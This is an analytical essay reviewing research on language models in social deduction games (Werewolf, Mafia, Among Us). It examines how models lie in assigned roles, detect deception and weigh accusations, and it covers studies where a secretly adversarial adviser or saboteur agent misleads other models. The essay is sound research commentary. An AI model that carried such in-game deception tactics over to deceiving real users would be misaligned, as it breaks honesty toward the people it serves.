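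The judge did no better from a werewolf's position (25.9%) than from a villager's (24.4%) or the Doctor's (27.1%). This is odd, because a real werewolf knows who its partner is. If three players sound like liars and two of them are the werewolf and its partner, the third is probably the Jester. Mittal describes the judge as reading the public transcript, so it may not have had this information. If it did know the partner's name, it made little use of it. Either way, its score doesn't show that the werewolves in the games couldn't recognize the Jester.

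### What the werewolves should have known

The werewolves' votes are better evidence about reasoning than the villagers' losses. On the first day, at least one werewolf voted against the Jester in 60–70% of GPT-4.1's games, 30–40% of Llama's and 20–30% of DeepSeek's. Werewolves, villagers and Doctors were all told that they lose if the village votes out the Jester, and were warned not to vote for someone just for looking suspicious.

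The flag rates give a rough idea of what a werewolf could have inferred. Suppose all ten players are alive, each makes one statement, and an observer flags one of these statements as deceptive. In GPT-4.1's games without lessons, the average flag rate was 82.2% for the Jester's statements, 7.9% for a villager's and 10.3% for the Doctor's. A werewolf who knows that the speaker isn't its partner should therefore put the chance that it is the Jester at

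$$\frac{0.822}{0.822+6\times0.079+0.103}\approx 59\%$$

A villager who hears the same statement also has to consider that the speaker could be one of the two werewolves. The next table shows the same calculation for each model and how often the werewolves voted against the Jester in those games.

| Model | Villager's view: speaker is a werewolf | Villager's view: speaker is the Jester | Werewolf's view: speaker is the Jester | Games with a werewolf vote against the Jester on day 1 |
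|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 28% | 59% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42% | 21% | 33% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 18% | 28% | 30% |

The percentages are approximate, since real players make several statements and some of the observers had secret knowledge, but they show why villagers and werewolves should respond differently to the same cue. When a villager hears a statement that sounds deceptive, the speaker is most likely a werewolf. When a GPT-4.1 werewolf hears one from a player other than its partner, the speaker is most likely the one player the werewolf must not vote out.

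GPT-4.1's werewolves had the best grounds for recognizing the Jester, yet they voted against the Jester most often. This is the experiment's strongest evidence of cue reading, because reasoning from the payoffs would have led them to do the opposite, while following suspicion and sparing only a partner would have produced the votes they cast.

The other two models are harder to interpret. A werewolf who voted at random among the players outside its team would hit the Jester about one time in eight. If two werewolves did this independently, at least one would hit the Jester in roughly a quarter of games. DeepSeek's rate is no different from that, and Llama's is only slightly higher. Their werewolves weren't clearly avoiding the Jester, but they weren't clearly drawn to the Jester either. (Pooling games with and without lessons, the difference between GPT-4.1's 13 games out of 20 and DeepSeek's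 5 is unlikely to be chance, with p = 0.025.)

Honest players rarely drew suspicion in GPT-4.1's games, so a werewolf that voted for whoever sounded deceptive, while sparing its partner, had almost no one to vote for except the Jester. In the other models' games, several innocent players also sounded deceptive, so werewolves could have followed the same cue and usually picked a villager. DeepSeek's werewolves could therefore have played well without reasoning better than GPT-4.1's.

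### Other explanations for the werewolves' votes

The instructions may have pushed werewolves toward voting for the Jester. They told werewolves to mimic how a genuine villager would think, and never to vote against a partner unless their cover required it. A werewolf who follows both instructions will tend to vote for the most suspicious player outside its team. The warning about the Jester conflicts with this tendency, so the model had to reconcile its instructions, which is a slightly different task from working out what the Jester wants.

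After every statement, the program also asked each observer to consider whether the statement helped "Werewolves or Villagers", without mentioning the Jester. The players therefore spent the day rating each other's honesty and thinking in terms of two sides, which could easily encourage the behavior the experiment measures.

Mittal calls a werewolf's vote for the Jester strictly self-defeating, but that depends on whether the vote changes the outcome. On the first day of GPT-4.1's games, the leading target received 82% of the votes on average, or about eight votes out of ten. Without the two werewolves' votes, the Jester would usually still have had a majority. A werewolf who thinks the outcome is settled loses nothing by voting with the majority, and looks better if the target turns out to be a villager. The werewolves' statements before the vote would be better evidence of whether they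 understood the danger. If they did, they should have argued for a different target while others could still change their minds.

The paper also counts it as self-sabotage when werewolves kill the Jester at night. Its figure of 19 self-sabotaged games out of 20 for GPT-4.1 combines 13 day-1 votes and 6 night kills. The night kills shouldn't count, because a Jester killed at night can't win and the werewolves had been told they could eliminate the Jester then. At worst, they wasted a kill that could have gone to a villager. In GPT-4.1's games with lessons, the werewolves killed the Jester four times and won one of those games, so the kill didn't guarantee a loss.

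Those kills probably weren't clever either. GPT-4.1's Jester never spoke in the seven games where the werewolves killed it. Mittal attributes the silence to low bids for speaking turns, but the Jester may have died on the first night, before anyone had spoken, in which case the werewolves would have had no behavior to judge.

Mittal also reports that the werewolves soon corrected their mistake. The share of GPT-4.1 werewolves voting against the Jester fell from 60% on the first day to 13% on the second and zero on the third. But this share would have fallen even if no werewolf had learned anything, because the game ends when the village votes out the Jester, and after the werewolves kill the Jester, nobody can vote against that player.

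### What the Jesters learned

In the games with lessons, the model that had played the Jester reviewed each finished game. It received its private notes, the whole conversation and its existing lessons, and wrote down what to do, what to avoid and which tactics had worked. The program added any new lessons to the Jester's instructions for the next game and left the other roles' instructions unchanged.

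With lessons, the Jester's wins rose from three to seven for DeepSeek and from four to six for Llama, but fell from seven to six for GPT-4.1. Even the largest of these changes is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.18 in an exact test). The villagers won three fewer games with both DeepSeek and Llama. Mittal calls this a substitution effect, in which the Jester's progress takes wins from the villagers and not from the werewolves. But the werewolves had only one win to lose with either model, so the villagers were almost certain to lose wins if the Jester gained them.

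The order of the games doesn't provide much evidence of learning either. Llama's Jester won two of its first five games with lessons and four of the next five, but it improved just as much without lessons, from one win to three.

In the main games, each role always belonged to the same named player, and one of DeepSeek's lessons mentions a player called Joy. To rule out an effect of names, Mittal reran the experiment for GPT-4.1 with the roles shuffled among the players. This time the lessons raised the Jester's win rate by 31 percentage points, whereas in the main games they had lowered it by 10. That 10-point drop was only one game, so the reversal isn't surprising, but it makes the abstract's claim that self-learning hurts GPT-4.1 doubtful.

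The werewolves' mistake was more robust. With shuffled roles and lessons, they still voted against the Jester on the first day in 93% of games, so their behavior in the main games wasn't a reaction to a particular name.

Mittal then looked for theory of mind in the text of the 141 lessons. A first-order lesson is a plain instruction, such as to question players already under scrutiny. A second-order lesson is about how others will see the Jester. A third-order lesson contrasts two impressions, for example seeming wolf-like without seeming to be on the villagers' side. A good Jester needs the third kind, because players who see through the act won't vote for the Jester.

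A keyword program classified eight of DeepSeek's lessons (15.4%) as third-order, compared with two of GPT-4.1's (4.8%) and none of Llama's. Mittal connects this ranking to how much each model gained from its lessons, but in the main games the two rankings differ. Llama gained 20 points with no third-order lessons, while GPT-4.1 had two and lost 10 points. The rankings agree only if GPT-4.1's gain is taken from the shuffled rerun and the others' from the main games. Even then, with three models, they could easily agree by chance.

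The classification is not very reliable. Two language models repeated it and ranked the three models in the same order, but their labels for individual lessons agreed with the keyword program's no better than chance. The program looks for phrases like "wolf-like" and "villager-aligned", which DeepSeek used a lot, so it may be measuring vocabulary. DeepSeek's Jester wrote down the right idea several times, which the other two models did not do regularly. Nobody tested whether those lessons changed how it played.

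### Other rules and newer models

The werewolf.chat rules page *Jester* describes an online version of Werewolf in which a Jester who is voted out wins individually but the game continues, so one of the ordinary sides can also win. Under that rule, a werewolf should benefit when the village wastes a vote on the Jester. A model that had learned this rule from its training text might follow it and vote against the Jester, even though Mittal's instructions stated a different rule.

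A cleaner experiment would run the same game under both rules, with identical roles and almost identical instructions, and change only what happens when the village votes out the Jester. Werewolves who reason from payoffs should avoid voting for the Jester under Mittal's rule and go along with the vote under the other rule, while those who follow suspicion should vote the same way under both. Mittal's control can't separate these effects because removing the Jester both changes the payoffs and takes away a suspicious-looking player.

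Mittal reports that Doctors protected themselves on 105 of 112 nights, yet also that werewolves killed the Doctor more often than any other role. Both figures can be right if the count of kills includes failed attempts. If Doctors who protected themselves did die, the protection wasn't working, and the villages were weaker than the rules intended.

All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. The instructions include the rule about the Jester, and a werewolf needs only to infer that a player who sounds guilty but isn't its partner may be the Jester. A model that thinks at length before voting could plausibly do that. No rerun on newer models seems to have appeared. A Werewolf study from the following month, *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), uses nine players on the usual two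 sides, with no Jester who gains by looking suspicious.

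## Do models weigh the accuser or follow the accusation?

Accusations also test strategic inference, and they occur in nearly every game of Werewolf, while few games include a Jester. Werewolves have a motive to accuse innocent players, so a listener has to consider what the accuser wants. A listener who simply becomes more suspicious of the accused player is treating the accusation as just another behavioral cue.

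### How much should an accusation change?

Suppose Mina is a villager in a seven-player game with two werewolves, and Oskar accuses Lena. Before he spoke, each of the other six players had a 0.33 chance of being a werewolf, and there were 15 possible pairs of werewolves.

The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from any study. In it, everyone on the village's side counts as a villager, and each player accuses one person. Werewolves never accuse each other and pick at random among the five villagers. Villagers either guess at random or are twice as likely to accuse any given werewolf as any given villager.

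| Oskar | Lena | Possible pairs | Chance that Oskar accuses Lena if villagers guess | The same if villagers favor werewolves 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | Werewolf | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Werewolf | Villager | 4 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Villager | Werewolf | 4 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Villager | Villager | 6 | 1/6 | 1/8 |

Multiplying the number of pairs by the chance of the accusation gives the weight of each row. Lena's probability of being a werewolf is the weight of the rows where she is one, divided by the total. If villagers guess, that is

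$$\frac{4\times\frac16}{4\times\frac15+4\times\frac16+6\times\frac16}\approx 0.27$$

and if they favor werewolves 2 to 1, it is

$$\frac{4\times\frac14}{4\times\frac15+4\times\frac14+6\times\frac18}\approx 0.39$$

If villagers only guess, the accusation should make Mina slightly less suspicious of Lena, because a werewolf would never accuse its partner. The probability that Lena is a werewolf rises only if villagers are at least 1.44 times as likely to accuse a given werewolf as a given villager.

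Oskar's own probability of being a werewolf hardly changes, falling from 0.33 to 0.32 in the first case and to 0.31 in the second. It falls only because he didn't accuse Mina, whom a werewolf would have accused one time in five. Accusing someone is not in itself evidence of innocence if both sides do it equally often.

### The belief-shift experiment

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how much accusations change models' beliefs. They had seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) play 200 games with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary villagers. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. Two of the researchers relabeled 150 of these messages, and their consensus matched Claude's label on 144.

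The models read games rather than playing them. Each model read a game up to a marked message, from the viewpoint of a surviving player on the village's side, and rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). It then saw the message along with its own earlier ratings and reported how far its belief about each player had shifted, again from −3 to +3. Yang and colleagues tested 29 models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. They tested 11 of these both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations.

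Even before the message, the models could partly distinguish werewolves from villagers. Models with up to 4 billion parameters rated true werewolves 0.80 points higher than true villagers on average, and models with at least 30 billion rated them 1.31 points higher.

A direct accusation by a villager raised suspicion of the target by an average of 0.98 points, and one by a werewolf raised it by 0.74. A milder statement of suspicion had about half as much effect. Suspicion of the accuser also fell, by 0.51 points for villagers and 0.34 for werewolves.

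The next table groups the results by the model's rating of the accuser before the accusation. A rating of −2 or −3 counts as "trusted" and +2 or +3 as "distrusted". The first four columns of numbers show the shift in suspicion of the target, and the last shows the shift in suspicion of the accuser. The bottom row comes from a smaller test of closed models.

| Model size | Target, trusted villager accuses | Target, trusted werewolf accuses | Target, distrusted villager accuses | Target, distrusted werewolf accuses | Distrusted werewolf who accuses |
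|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.56 |
| 5–9 billion | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.71 |
| 10–29 billion | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 30 billion or more | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| All 40 open configurations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Six closed models | 0.63 | 0.81 | −0.46 | −0.62 | 0.87 |

### Is it a mistake to believe a trusted werewolf?

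Yang and colleagues emphasize that trusted accusers had about the same effect whether they were villagers (0.94) or werewolves (0.96). They conclude that models accept an accusation from a player they trust without considering that the accuser may be mistaken or lying.

The comparison doesn't show that, because a listener can't see the accuser's card and should react equally to two equally trusted accusers unless something else in the message or the game distinguishes them. If a model mistakenly trusts a werewolf, believing the werewolf's accusation is a result of that earlier mistake rather than a separate mistake.

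Accusations in these games were also worth listening to. Yang and colleagues report separate averages for true and false accusations, along with an overall average, from which we can estimate the share that were true. For example, true accusations by trusted villagers shifted the largest open models by 0.92 points, false ones by 1.08 and all of them together by 0.96, so about three quarters must have been true. The other rows vary, but overall they suggest that roughly two thirds of villagers' accusations named a werewolf, compared with about a tenth of werewolves'.

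If Mina has no opinion of Oskar, he is a villager with probability 2/3. After his accusation, Lena's probability of being a werewolf should be about

$$\frac23\times0.67+\frac13\times0.10\approx0.48$$

which is well above the 0.33 she started with. A careful reasoner who knew how these models play would also have moved toward the accusation. The average shift is therefore poor evidence of gullibility, although the seven-point scale doesn't convert to probabilities and so can't show whether the models moved too far.

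### Accusers whom the model already distrusts

The reactions to distrusted accusers are better evidence. If Mina were certain that Oskar was a werewolf, one of the other five players would have to be his partner, so the probability that Lena was a werewolf would start at 0.20. Oskar's accusation of Lena should then lower it to about 0.10. Yet on average across the 40 configurations, suspicion of the target rose slightly when the distrusted accuser was a werewolf (0.14) and rose more when the distrusted accuser was a villager (0.33).

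Distrust isn't certainty, though, and the right reaction depends on how reliable it is. Let $q$ be the probability that the accuser is a werewolf. Using the rough rates above, and assuming that the accusation itself barely changes $q$, the target's probability is

$$0.40-0.20q\ \text{ before the accusation, and }\ 0.67-0.57q\ \text{ after it.}$$

The two are equal when $q$ is about 0.73. A listener whose $q$ is lower than that should still move toward the accusation. Since distrusted villagers seem to have been right a little less often than trusted ones, the true threshold is probably closer to 0.7.

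Confidence intervals narrow as observations accumulate, so their widths give a rough estimate of how reliable the models' distrust was. By this estimate, about nine in ten of the accusers that the largest open models distrusted were werewolves, compared with about eight in ten for models with 5 to 9 billion parameters and two in three for the smallest models.

The smallest models' distrust was therefore so unreliable that some movement toward the accusation was reasonable, even if the models didn't arrive at it by reasoning. Models with 5 to 29 billion parameters identified the werewolves well enough that an accusation from a distrusted player should have made them less suspicious of the target, but it made them more suspicious. The largest open models did become slightly less suspicious of the target when the distrusted accuser really was a werewolf (−0.12).

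The ratings of the accuser are even harder to defend. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters became noticeably *less* suspicious of a distrusted player after that player accused someone, although in the simple calculation above an accusation should barely change how suspicious the accuser looks. These models seem to have accepted the accuser's whole account of the game, in which the target is the villain and the accuser is helping the village.

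### What the closed models did

Yang and colleagues list the absence of closed models from their main study as a limitation, but an appendix reports a preliminary test of six: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models separated werewolves from villagers by 2.01 points before the message. When a werewolf made a direct accusation, the closed models became slightly less suspicious of the target (−0.13) and more suspicious of the werewolf (+0.50). Even the largest open models had followed the accusation.

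A model could resist accusations simply because it rarely changes its mind. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, show how to separate this from good judgment. They had simulated users dispute models' answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, and calculated

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is how often the model gives in when the user is right, $F$ is how often it gives in when the user is wrong, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A stubborn model lowers both rates and gains nothing in $d'$. Of the seven models they tested, only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro discriminated well.

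A similar check on the werewolf data is to subtract the shift after a distrusted werewolf's accusation from the shift after a trusted one's. The difference is 0.42 points for the smallest models, 1.12 for the largest open ones and 1.43 for the closed ones. The closed models distinguished more between accusers, so they weren't just more resistant to accusations in general.

The observers may also have picked up on something in the accusation itself. When they had no strong opinion of the accuser (a rating from −1 to +1), they moved 0.35 points toward a villager's accusation but only 0.05 toward a werewolf's, and they became 0.43 points more suspicious of the accusing werewolf. Some of this difference could be because the observer was sometimes the Seer, who might have already checked the target and known the accusation was false, or because the werewolves in this group had slightly worse ratings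 to begin with.

Judging an accusation by its source hurts honest players who are already distrusted. When a distrusted villager accused someone, the closed models' suspicion of that villager rose by 1.14 points, more than it did for a distrusted werewolf who made an accusation. A wrongly suspected villager who tries to help by naming a werewolf would therefore only draw more suspicion.

### Did showing the models their own ratings affect the result?

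Yang and colleagues acknowledge that showing a model its earlier ratings may have anchored it to them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured a similar effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice or left the advice blank, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not.

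If the same thing happened in the Werewolf test, the true shifts are larger than the reported ones. But Kumaran and colleagues also found that models give more weight to advice that contradicts them than an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. Asking a model how far its belief has shifted may also suggest that it should have shifted, although zero was the most common answer in every size group.

The bigger concern for source trust is that the reminder included the model's opinion of the accuser. A model that reads "you think this player is a werewolf" just before judging that player's accusation gets help it wouldn't have during a game, so the larger models' resistance to distrusted accusers could be weaker in real play. Hiding the earlier ratings in half of the trials would test this.

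### When two players accuse each other

In Costa and Vicente's four-player Mafia game, the mafioso almost always responds to the detective's accusation by accusing the detective, so following the accusation doesn't help the villager choose between them. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini chose correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 50.6%, which is about chance. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it was leaning toward believing the detective, then voted against her.

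The player who accuses first is more likely to be the detective, because the detective has a result to report from the start, while a mafioso who has just been exposed has to say something in reply. But the models were influenced by speaking order, which was random and so contained no information about anyone's role. Detectives won 71.7% of games when they spoke last, compared with 64.6% overall, and mafiosi gained 6 points from speaking last.

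Speaking first can be a disadvantage in larger groups. In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026), language models played Mafia either by speaking in turn or by broadcasting their statements. Later speakers named the first speaker in 49% of their statements when they took turns, compared with 18% when they broadcast. The group voted out the first speaker, usually an innocent citizen, 1.66 times as often as it would have if speaking order made no difference.

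Landslide votes, with at least 75% of the ballots against one player, were equally common with broadcasting and with turn-taking. They targeted a mafia member 2.53 times as often as chance with broadcasting, but only 1.08 times as often with turn-taking. When three players repeat an earlier accusation, a listener has heard one piece of evidence four times, and a cue reader who counts accusers will overrate it.

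In nearly every version of the experiment, the mafia were more likely to kill citizens who had voted against a mafia member that day. A villager who thinks strategically about why the mafia chose a particular victim therefore has reason to look again at whom the victim had accused.

### Knowing whom to distrust without acting on it

Source trust can also fail when others repeat a false claim. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model different parts of the evidence about an object's final location. A majority of the group found the right location in 72.5% of runs when all five were honest, but in only 14.2% when one key witness lied. All three models tested, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, did much worse with a liar present. Honest agents kept repeating the false testimony after the liar had left, so a listener who judged only the current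 speaker would have found only honest speakers.

Models take motives into account in simple settings. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, let GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise a guess after seeing another player's answer. Both models moved less toward the answer when it was given as advice than when they had secretly observed it, and they moved less when the two players were competing. But when models judged products from 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, their judgments barely correlated with those of a rational listener who allows for the speaker's incentives (r < 0.2). Prompts that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the match considerably.

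Other models failed to use judgments they could make when asked. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5, an adviser who secretly wanted them to fail at tasks such as avoiding an online scam. The models' success rate fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points. Yet when the researchers asked them to rate the advised action before taking it, they reliably rated good advice above bad. Something similar may have happened to the 405-billion-parameter Llama model that approved Avalon teams because evil players asked to join them. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) studies such compliance in both people and models.

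*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separates whom agents trust from how they use that trust. Five agents negotiated a series of deals while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each game, every agent updated a trust score for each of the others. In the main setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. Yet agents that received only their trust scores did not reach significantly more agreements than agents that received none.

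Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok agents the same scores and instructions on how to use them. In a second setting, with fewer hard bargainers, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had formed their trust. Since the scores were unchanged, the gain came from using them better. The full set of instructions brought no such gain for Gemini, even though its trust scores had been more accurate than Grok's in the main setting.

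## Which skill shows when models' beliefs are recorded during play?

The agents that Sarker and colleagues studied could identify a saboteur but still reached no more deals than before. Judged only by the number of deals, they would have seemed bad at judging each other. Win rates in social deduction games can mislead in the same way, because they depend on what all the players do with their beliefs. Some experiments therefore ask players what they believe during the game.

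### What goes into a win

A game in AmongUs-X, Mirakhor's Among Us simulator, can end in four ways. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or by voting out every impostor. The impostors win by killing until the crew no longer outnumbers them, or by surviving until time runs out. Only voting out the impostors requires anyone to name one, and the impostors can win either way without changing anyone's mind.

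The number of impostors matters more than who plays them. In self-play, crews of four won 94% of the time against one impostor and 46% against two. Mirakhor attributes the drop to impostors covering for each other, but arithmetic may explain much of it. A lone impostor has to get rid of three crewmates, while a pair only has to get rid of two, and the crew has to vote out both impostors.

Winning also depends on the side a model plays and on its opponent. When Mirakhor had 37 pairs of models play each other and then swap sides, the crew won in 26 pairs regardless of which model played it. In self-play, GPT-5.4 judged roles more accurately than Qwen3-32B, but its crews won less often (63% of games versus 78%), possibly because they faced better impostors.

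### How AmongUs-X records beliefs

Rahimirad and colleagues could follow GRAIL's beliefs because the program stores them as numbers, but an experimenter has to ask a language model for its beliefs. AmongUs-X prompts every living player twice per meeting, before anyone speaks and again after the discussion, just before the vote. Each player reports its probability that each other player is an impostor and how it is inclined to vote.

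Mirakhor ran 1,920 self-play games with 21 models and 6,798 cross-play games with 20 of them. Eleven of the 21 models were open-weight, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and came from the Llama 3, Gemma 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. The other ten were closed, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The benchmark has eight measures, and two of them matter most here. The first is detection. If $b_i(j)$ is the probability that player $i$ gives for $j$ being an impostor, and $y_j$ is 1 if $j$ really is one and 0 otherwise, then the player's error in a game of $n$ players is

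$$C_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(b_i(j)-y_j\big)^2$$

and the detection score is $1-C_i$. Suppose Mina plays with four others and only Oskar is an impostor. If she puts him at 70% and everyone else at 10%, her error is 0.03 and her score is 0.97. If she shrugs and says 25% for each of them, she still scores 0.81. So a score has to be compared with what a player would get by just stating the base rate.

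| Game | Base rate among the other players | Score for stating the base rate | Average score of the 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 25% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 20% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 40% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 33% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

With one impostor, the models' errors were roughly 30% smaller than those of a player who knows only the rules. With two impostors, the average model did no better than that player. The base rates shift a little as players die, but not enough to change this. Mirakhor writes that "detection is solved but deception is not", though the first half of that claim is hard to reconcile with the table.

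The same comparison with the base rate helps show the effect of scale. Stating the base rate would score about 0.80 over all four game sizes. Average detection was 0.80 for open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, 0.79 for those of 8 billion and 0.83 for those of 26 to 70 billion. The smaller models therefore showed almost no detection, and the larger ones a modest amount. Among the closed models, the stronger group scored 0.839 and the cheaper group 0.833, so the benefit of scale seems to flatten out.

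### Did the impostors really fail to deceive?

The second measure, deceptive efficacy, is how much suspicion of an impostor falls during a meeting:

$$\Delta S_i=\text{average over crewmates } j \text{ of } \big(b_j^{\text{before}}(i)-b_j^{\text{after}}(i)\big)$$

If the crew thinks Oskar is 30% likely to be an impostor before the meeting and 45% likely after it, his score is −0.15. All 21 models averaged below zero in self-play, from −0.005 for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation to −0.167 for Gemma 4 31B. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won a good share of games without deceiving anyone.

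But the measure covers the whole meeting, and the impostor is only one of the people talking. If a crewmate reports seeing Oskar next to the body, suspicion of him will rise whatever he says. A brilliant lie might limit the rise to 15 points when silence would have led to a rise of 40, and he would still score −0.15. To judge the lie, we would need to know how much the crew would have suspected him if he had said nothing.

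Two features of the simulator make his job even harder. First, it supplies the impostor with lies. After a kill, it picks a false alibi that places the impostor in a room not adjoining the scene, and before each meeting it offers three more options: a safe alibi, an accusation against a crewmate, or a false sighting of the victim. Second, it compares players' claims about where they were with its records, and can add the words "LIE DETECTED" to a listener's instructions. If this check uses the full log, the simulator can expose a lie it gave the impostor. If the check uses only what the listener saw, the listener still doesn't have to remember those observations to catch the lie.

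These aids are sensible, since impostors without them tended to confess or say nothing useful, but they make it hard to tell which skill a good detection score reflects. The same probability captures whether a crewmate witnessed the kill, read the program's note about a false alibi, worked out who stood to gain from an accusation, or disliked the way somebody talked.

### Ratings and skills

The best known result of AmongUs-X comes from its cross-play games, in which Mirakhor rated each model separately as crew and as impostor. Each rating is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's win rate in that role. Crew ratings correlated strongly with detection (r = +0.81) and with how much the crew agreed on a target (+0.83). Impostor ratings hardly correlated with deceptive efficacy (+0.22). They correlated better with a combination of kills and survival (+0.47), but that combination partly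 measures winning itself.

The crew result is weaker than it looks. The models played only 74 of the 380 possible matchups, so some had easier opponents than others, and clumsy impostors raise both a crew's win rate and its detection score. Mirakhor also computed Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill ratings, which account for opponent strength. With these ratings, the correlation with detection drops to +0.44 and +0.48. For 20 models, +0.44 is at the edge of statistical significance.

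The impostor result is also uncertain. If we treat the 20 models as a sample, the correlation of +0.22 for deceptive efficacy is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to +0.60, and the correlation of +0.47 for survival is compatible with one from about +0.03 to +0.76. Which of the two correlates better with the rating depends on the game. Deceptive efficacy was slightly ahead in the games with one impostor (+0.36 against +0.35 in the smaller game, +0.48 against +0.40 in the larger one), and survival was ahead only in the games with two impostors.

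In self-play, impostor wins correlated with deceptive efficacy at +0.65, although Mirakhor describes the relationship as essentially flat. This correlation is probably not evidence of good lying, because a model that detects badly lets its own impostors win and also fails to grow suspicious of them, even if they lie poorly. Holding detection constant, using the correlations in the thesis, reduces the +0.65 to about +0.16.

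The ratings show that readers of a leaderboard can't infer an impostor's skill at lying from its win rate, but they don't show that deception is irrelevant to winning. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* cites earlier work in which reasoning models had a higher "Deception Elo" than their skill at detection would suggest. Elo ratings are calculated from wins, so this one may not measure skill at lying either.

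### Can we take the stated beliefs at face value?

Recorded beliefs are useful only if the stated probabilities are accurate. Mirakhor checked this with expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean prediction and how often those predictions came true. The error was almost perfect in cross-play, at 0.009, but rose to 0.106 in self-play, meaning that stated probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

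The cross-play figure can't be right. According to the thesis, only 2% to 6% of the players being judged in cross-play were impostors, depending on the model doing the judging, but in these games at least one in five of the players a crewmate judges is an impostor. The cross-play data contain about 620 predictions per game, of which about 14 concern a real impostor, while the self-play data for the open models contain about 60 per game, of which about 17 do. The cross-play file therefore seems to hold hundreds of extra entries per game about players who weren't impostors, perhaps duplicates or blanks. On such data, a program that always gave a 0% chance of being an impostor would have an error of only about 0.02.

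Mirakhor attributes the larger self-play error to small samples, but Llama 3.2 3B made the most predictions of any model (10,648) and had one of the largest errors (0.164). GPT-5.4 Mini made a third as many and had the smallest error (0.017). The self-play figures are more credible, and they suggest that most models' stated beliefs are rough, and rougher with two impostors than with one.

For the open models, the program also measured belief a second way. It asked "Is this player the impostor?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". Across 78,838 pairs of answers, the two methods correlated at only +0.34, so a model's "belief" in these games depends a good deal on how the experimenter asks for it.

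Asking more often would instead help identify which remark changed a player's mind. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool that questions players after every public statement in a game of Mafia. It questions a copy of the player, so that answering can't affect the game. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of single accusations in a similar way, but their models were reading finished games.

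### What staged debate changed

Meetings in AmongUs-X have three stages. Players first report only where they were and what they saw, then question each other about contradictions, and finally say how they mean to vote. The program also assigns each speaker a part based on the evidence they hold, so an eyewitness becomes a "prosecutor" and a suspect becomes a "defender".

Mirakhor reports that without the stages, the crew's accuracy in ejecting impostors fell by 21.6 points, from 76.2% to 54.5% (the mismatch is presumably rounding). That would mean the format of the discussion matters more than the difference between a small model and a large one. But a chart of the same experiment shows successful ejections falling by 6.9 points, from 40.2% with the stages to 33.3% without. It also shows crews skipping the vote more often without the stages (47.3% against 37.3%).

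If the chart's figures are all shares of meetings, crews were right in 64% of their ejections with staged debate and 63% without it. On this reading, staged debate made crews more willing to vote but hardly changed whom they suspected. Comparing players' beliefs before and after each kind of meeting would show whether this is right.

### Scoring lies and lie detection separately

Agarwal and colleagues designed WOLF, the Werewolf engine that Mittal later adapted for the Jester experiment, to measure lying and lie detection separately. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, changed the subject or made something up. The other players judge the same statement. The paper doesn't name the language model that played.

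The detailed results don't support the conclusion that the models are good at deceiving but mediocre at detecting deception, though the headline figures seem to show this. Werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, while listeners' accusations of deception were right 71–73% of the time and their judgments overall were right 52% of the time.

One difficulty is that the truth in WOLF is whatever the speaker said about itself, which *Confident at the moment of action* calls a weaker standard than a logged fact. By that standard, everyone was lying. Werewolves labeled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive and ordinary villagers 107 of their 150, or 76% and 71%. A villager who holds back a suspicion apparently counts this as deception. (These totals don't fit the 31% in the abstract, and they cover 324 statements where the abstract has 7,320.)

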